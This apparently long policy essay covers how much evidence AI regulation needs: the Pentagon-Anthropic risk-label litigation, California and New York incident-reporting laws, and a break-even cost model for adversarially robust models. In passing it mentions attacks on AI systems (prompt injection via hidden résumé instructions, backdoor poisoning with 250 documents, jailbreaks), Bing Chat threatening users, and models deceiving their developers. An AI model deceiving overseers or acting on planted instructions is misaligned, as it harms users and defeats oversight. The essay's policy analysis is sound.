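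The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at a hearing in May, one of the two judges later in the majority worried that Claude was unpredictable, and the other called it a black box. Both descriptions would fit any language model that replaced it. Meanwhile, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. The government offered no evidence to explain why agencies would use a model from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

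Michael wrote the risk assessment while leading the contract negotiations. Pentagon regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, who had no stake in the contract. Anthropic also had an interest, in its business and reputation, and the technical account of its access came from its own head of public sector sales and services. That account calls for caution, as do Anthropic's figures on distillation, but the Pentagon had the systems and could have contradicted the account if it was wrong.

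The Pentagon's best argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is that an army may reasonably refuse to rely on a supplier of critical AI that keeps control over lawful military uses. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this control creates. Other developers had raised no such objections, and the Pentagon used many contractors whose products included Claude. The appeals majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude.

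Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without calling the company a security threat. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The first law requires officials to consider less drastic measures, and Judge Lin found no sign that they had. Hegseth had also ordered military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised this. In the appeals court, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

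On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

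## How much evidence is enough to act, and how can more be gathered?

A government needs less evidence to make companies report attacks than to restrict what they build or sell. Researchers on both sides of the main dispute over evidence in AI policy accept this, but they disagree about whether reporting and disclosure rules should wait for more study. California and New York have since passed reporting laws. These laws cover almost none of the attacks described so far, so they will do little to show how often attacks happen or how much damage they do.

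### SB 1047 and the call for evidence

The dispute over how much evidence AI policy needs grew out of SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. In an open letter, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both statements as examples of a broad new movement for evidence-based policy. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* also describes a sudden rise in calls for such policy, which implied that SB 1047 was not based on evidence.

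In the month of the veto, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that scientists still understand AI risks poorly, and that passing major laws without understanding these risks may do more harm than good. They concluded that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They also recommended measuring marginal risk, making developers more open about their models, and monitoring harm after release.

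The article defines neither "highly committal" nor "high", so it doesn't settle many actual cases. A ban on agents that can make payments would surely be highly committal, but a requirement to count attacks on them probably would not. How high the standard should be also depends on which mistake would be worse, and research alone can't answer that.

### Is the existing evidence skewed?

Casper and colleagues reply that a policy based only on existing evidence will neglect some risks, because the evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat sent threatening messages to some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. And a system can have a good safety record despite a danger that has not yet caused an accident, as the space shuttle Challenger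 did for nine flights before the launch that destroyed it.

AI companies also produce much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, accepts, citing Casper and colleagues, that the conference's ties to industry could be a problem, but believes its organisers could manage the conflicts of interest.

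Evidence on attacks against machine learning systems is skewed in both directions. Under-reporting makes attacks look rarer than they are, while generous assumptions about attackers' access to the system make them look easier. This is a reason to distrust both low incident counts and high laboratory success rates, but it doesn't alone show that the risk is greater than it seems.

Companies might also skew the evidence that reaches regulators. To study one way this could happen, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

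This is fairly good evidence that companies aren't overwhelming regulators with technical material through public comments. It doesn't cover private lobbying or company-funded research that others cite. It also measures what regulators received, which may differ from what influenced them. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

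### Is the demand for proof a delaying tactic?

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have long demanded more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and invite readers to compare this with the letter against SB 1047.

Calls for more evidence about attacks on AI systems are worded much like earlier calls for more evidence about smoking, but the evidence available is different. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody has a comparable body of evidence that attacks on AI systems cause mass casualties. The same argument can therefore be a pretext in one dispute and sound in another. The history of smoking justifies asking people who want more evidence what would satisfy them, but it does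 not justify assuming that nothing would.

The dispute became more personal when it turned to conflicts of interest. The 2024 article listed its authors' universities, but Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 authors also had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had cofounded firms such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name the companies. Several listed company ties when they returned to the subject in 2025.

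The criticism is fair, since a policymaker might read a call for a high standard of evidence differently if they knew that some of its authors worked for companies facing regulation. But the criticism doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The same article also favours more transparency about advanced models, which could burden those companies.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues mainly propose that the first AI rules should generate evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence may be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

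"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 rules that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. It also compares the list with the rules in place in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US as of February 2025. Only the EU had enacted incident reporting, and Canada and the UK had each adopted just one item, a government institute to study AI.

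A calculation shows when their argument works. Take the binding rule from the earlier invented example, which costs £20 million and would prevent half of a £100 million loss. If there is a 30% chance that the risk is serious, adopting the rule now has a negative expected value:

0.30 × £50 million − £20 million = −£5 million

Now suppose that a reporting duty would reveal whether the risk is serious before the loss occurs. The government could then adopt the rule only if it was needed:

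0.30 × (£50 million − £20 million) = £9 million

The reporting duty is therefore worth up to £9 million, even though the evidence is too weak to justify the rule itself. That maximum falls to £4.5 million if reports would reveal a serious risk only half the time, and to zero if they would never reveal it. Delay also reduces the value, because some of the loss may occur while officials wait for reports.

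One objection Casper and colleagues consider is that their rules would burden developers. They answer that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, and that the leading developers have already promised to do some of what the rules would require. This is plausible for OpenAI or Google, but Casper and colleagues don't estimate the cost for any developer. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI, but this assumes the dangers are large, which is part of what the paperwork is meant to establish.

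The other objection is that reporting rules could lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. That is a good answer if officials read the reports fairly, but a weaker one if they count every failed attempt as an attack, which would exaggerate the total as automatic labelling did for attacks on GitHub.

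A more serious problem is that paperwork may not produce evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, describes a law firm whose written policy required independent verification of an AI tool's output. One of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material. The policy did not specify how much checking the tool and the task required. A rule that requires companies to document their defences could fail in the same way unless it also requires them to measure how well those defences work.

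The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2024 article proposes studying what developers should report, and its examples include model theft and unauthorised access. Its authors see no solid evidence for current thresholds based on computing power, so they want more rigorous research before governments decide which models reporting rules should cover. Casper and colleagues would use the imperfect thresholds now, since a mistake would only cause some extra paperwork. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on reporting rules, because a government can easily change a threshold later and will learn little until it sets one.

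The gap had narrowed further by June 2025. After the veto, Newsom had asked three academics to propose a new approach, and five of the 2024 article's authors worked on the resulting report. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) state that evidence includes predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harm. They point out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They recommend public disclosure, outside testing and reporting of harmful events, all of which are also on Casper and colleagues' list.

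### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Companies face their own version of the problem when they decide whether to pay for a defence. A robust model is one that developers have trained to resist adversarial examples, usually at some cost in ordinary accuracy. Raff and colleagues propose a simple model of when the trade is worthwhile. Let:

- A be the accuracy of the ordinary model
- p be the share of inputs that are attacks
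- n be the cost of an ordinary error
- a be the cost of a successful attack
- z be the accuracy that the robust model gives up

Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model misjudges attacked inputs no more often than other inputs. The average cost of errors per decision is then:

Ordinary model: n(1 − p)(1 − A) + ap

Robust model: n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + ap(1 − A + z)

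Setting the two costs equal and cancelling the terms they share gives:

apA = z × [n(1 − p) + ap]

z = apA ÷ [n(1 − p) + ap]

This is the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting. Raff and colleagues start from the same two costs, but their printed simplification leaves out a factor of z. Their result for equal costs, z = pA, is still correct. The table uses the full formula for a model that is 95% accurate.

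| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 48 points |
| 0.1% | 0.095 points | 0.94 points | 8.6 points |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 points | 0.095 points | 0.94 points |

The answer depends almost entirely on incidence (p) and harm (the ratio of a to n), the two quantities that researchers have measured worst. Developers routinely measure accuracy, but raising it from 95% to 99% would change every figure in the table by only about 4%.

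Résumé screening is one of the few uses of machine learning with a measured attack rate. About 0.07% of the résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined contained hidden instructions. If interviewing one of these applicants costs an employer no more than an ordinary screening mistake, a robust model is worth a loss of only about 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. But rare attacks can justify a much larger loss if they are harmful enough. If 0.003% of inputs are attacks and each does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, a robust model is worth a loss of 22 percentage points.

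The formula leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues report that a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year, 100 of them are attacks, and each successful attack costs £100. The ordinary model loses £10,000 a year to attacks. A robust model that gave up no accuracy would still misjudge 5% of the attacked inputs, so it would save £9,500 a year. If the ordinary model cost £1,000 to train, the robust one could cost around £100,000 even at the low end of that range.

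Both assumptions about attacks favour the robust model, since real attacks sometimes fail against ordinary models and sometimes succeed against robust ones. But this formula, like the earlier one for yearly losses, leaves out the chance that a better defence would discourage attackers.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. They may well be right, but they used their own judgement to choose the attack rates that support this conclusion. For example, they put the rate of poisoning close to zero, and suggest that an attacker who had to alter a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. Souly and colleagues have since planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. This weakens that reasoning, but does not show that anyone carries out such attacks in practice.

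A company can replace some of this judgement with measurement. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate an upper limit on the attack rate. If reviewers find no attacks among 300 decisions, the rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. If a company loses 100 times as much from an attack as from an ordinary error, the most accuracy worth giving up for a defence is 48 points at a 1% attack rate, 8.6 points at 0.1% and 0.94 points at 0.01%. The check works only if reviewers can recognise attacks.

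### What the new reporting laws leave out

California replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, a narrower law passed in September 2025. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency, meant to carry out the recommendations of the California report. The law requires large frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them.

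Few attacks would qualify under California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights, theft of the weights, and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", but *AISN #63*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explains that this means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage.

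New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act's final version adopts some of California's key definitions but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. An article on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, gives the same condition for access to weights, that somebody must die or be injured. It also lists cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, but these are failures of the model rather than attacks by an outsider.

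The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of incidents. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which Article 3 defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers may therefore have to report an attack that injures nobody. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights.

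| Event | California | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Not reportable | Only if it causes another serious harm |
| Hidden instructions make an agent leak private data | Not reportable | Not reportable | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights |
| An attack fails | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

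None of the losses described earlier would have met the American definitions. The Instagram, Grok and Shanghai cases caused no deaths or physical injuries, and nowhere near $1 billion in property damage. Distillation would not qualify either, because it copies a model's answers without accessing its weights. Meta had to report the Instagram case under ordinary data breach laws, which don't require death or injury.

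The narrow definition makes sense for alerting the authorities to a disaster. It is a poor way to learn about attacks, because even a long record without a catastrophe provides little evidence about the risk. Casper and colleagues describe process rules as neutral between risks, but a rule with a high threshold for harm collects evidence about catastrophes and leaves out smaller losses. It also omits model theft without injury, one of the incidents that the 2024 article suggested developers might report.

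The incident reports will contain little information for calculating a rate. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists four items for these reports: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A researcher would also need to know how many people used the system, how many similar attempts failed and how much the victims lost.

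Requiring companies to report the incidents they discover can also discourage them from looking. Companies already have a reason not to record dangers, because the records may be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns about engineers who put safety concerns in emails. A reporting law should therefore require some monitoring as well.

A more useful form could be short, with each company reporting once a year how many decisions its system made, how many attacks it detected, what share of planted test attacks its monitoring caught, and its total losses from attacks. These figures would supply most of the inputs to the break-even formula. Companies would have to share them with the regulator in confidence, since a public list of undefended weaknesses would help attackers. The regulator could publish totals for each industry. Small firms might reasonably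 be exempt, although attacks on them would then go uncounted.

### What can an audit add?

Outside auditors can check figures that a company would prefer to present favourably. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York dropped a similar requirement, along with protection for whistleblowers, from the final version of its act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

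How much an audit reveals about attacks depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who only confirms that a developer followed its own security policy could miss failures, just as a similar audit could approve the policy of the law firm whose lawyer filed invented material. An auditor who runs adaptive attacks and inspects the logs could estimate how easily attacks succeed and how often they occur. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues write that readers of an outside assessment also need to know how much time and access the assessors had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to publish bad results.

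Audits of frontier developers would also miss many attacks, because the companies that use AI to screen résumés or check identities see attacks that the model's developer may never hear about. An industry regulator could audit a random sample of these companies. This would probably cost less than auditing all of them, and it would give a better estimate of how common attacks are than a collection of news stories.

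### Reports from outside researchers

People outside the company find many of the weaknesses in its AI systems. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. About 40% offered rewards for reports.

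Vendors that do mention AI risks accept some kinds of attack much more readily than others.

| Kind of weakness | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

These numbers are small, but the pattern fits the vendors' interests, since model extraction threatens their own property. Vendors also have practical reasons for exclusions. Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely, and OpenAI excludes some problems it can't fix directly. This is a sensible way to decide which reports deserve a reward, but it makes a vendor's list of accepted reports a poor guide to which attacks are common.

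A shared catalogue might help researchers and security teams know when they are discussing the same weakness. Security teams track ordinary software flaws by CVE identifiers, reference numbers that usually apply to a flaw in a particular product. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) consider what would happen if machine learning flaws also received CVE identifiers. They note that when US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means those with a CVE identifier.

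Assigning identifiers to machine learning flaws could push organisations to deal with weaknesses that only academics now discuss, but it could also create duties that nobody can meet. No patch removes prompt injection in general, so an agency that had to eliminate every numbered flaw might have to stop using language models. Identifiers would work better for flaws in particular products, with a separate category for general weaknesses that organisations can only reduce.

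Researchers also need permission to look for flaws. According to the California report, many developers' terms of service prohibit safety research, so anyone who demonstrates a flaw risks losing their account or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and supporters signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the vendor policies that mention AI risks, but in only 18% of those that don't.

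Attackers could pose as researchers to gain the protection of a safe harbour. A distillation campaign and a large safety test can both involve thousands of similar questions from a few accounts. The safe harbour could reduce this problem by requiring researchers to register large tests in advance and report their findings to the developer first. These requirements would hinder some independent work, particularly by people who don't trust the developer, so registration should probably be required only above a certain number of queries.

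Even with full protection, researchers would mainly produce evidence about feasibility rather than incidence.

### Deciding in advance what the evidence would change

The 2024 article proposes a "blueprint" that would match possible findings to policy responses before anyone knows the results. Casper and colleagues call its milestones "unworkably vague", and they are right that the article gives no worked example.

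For example, a regulator could announce that it will require adaptive testing of banks' identity checks if a confidential survey finds attacks on more than 0.1% of checks, and that it will end the survey if two years of good data show attacks on fewer than 0.01%. People who disagree about how common attacks are could still agree to this plan, because each side expects the figures to prove it right. It would also make it harder for officials to choose their evidence afterwards.

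When the first successful attack could do irreversible damage, as with an agent that controls a power grid, regulators should act on test results rather than wait for real attacks. For example, if a capable team took control of the agent within a fixed number of attempts, a regulator could immediately require a human to approve the agent's most dangerous actions. The regulator could relax the requirement if later versions withstood equally determined attacks.
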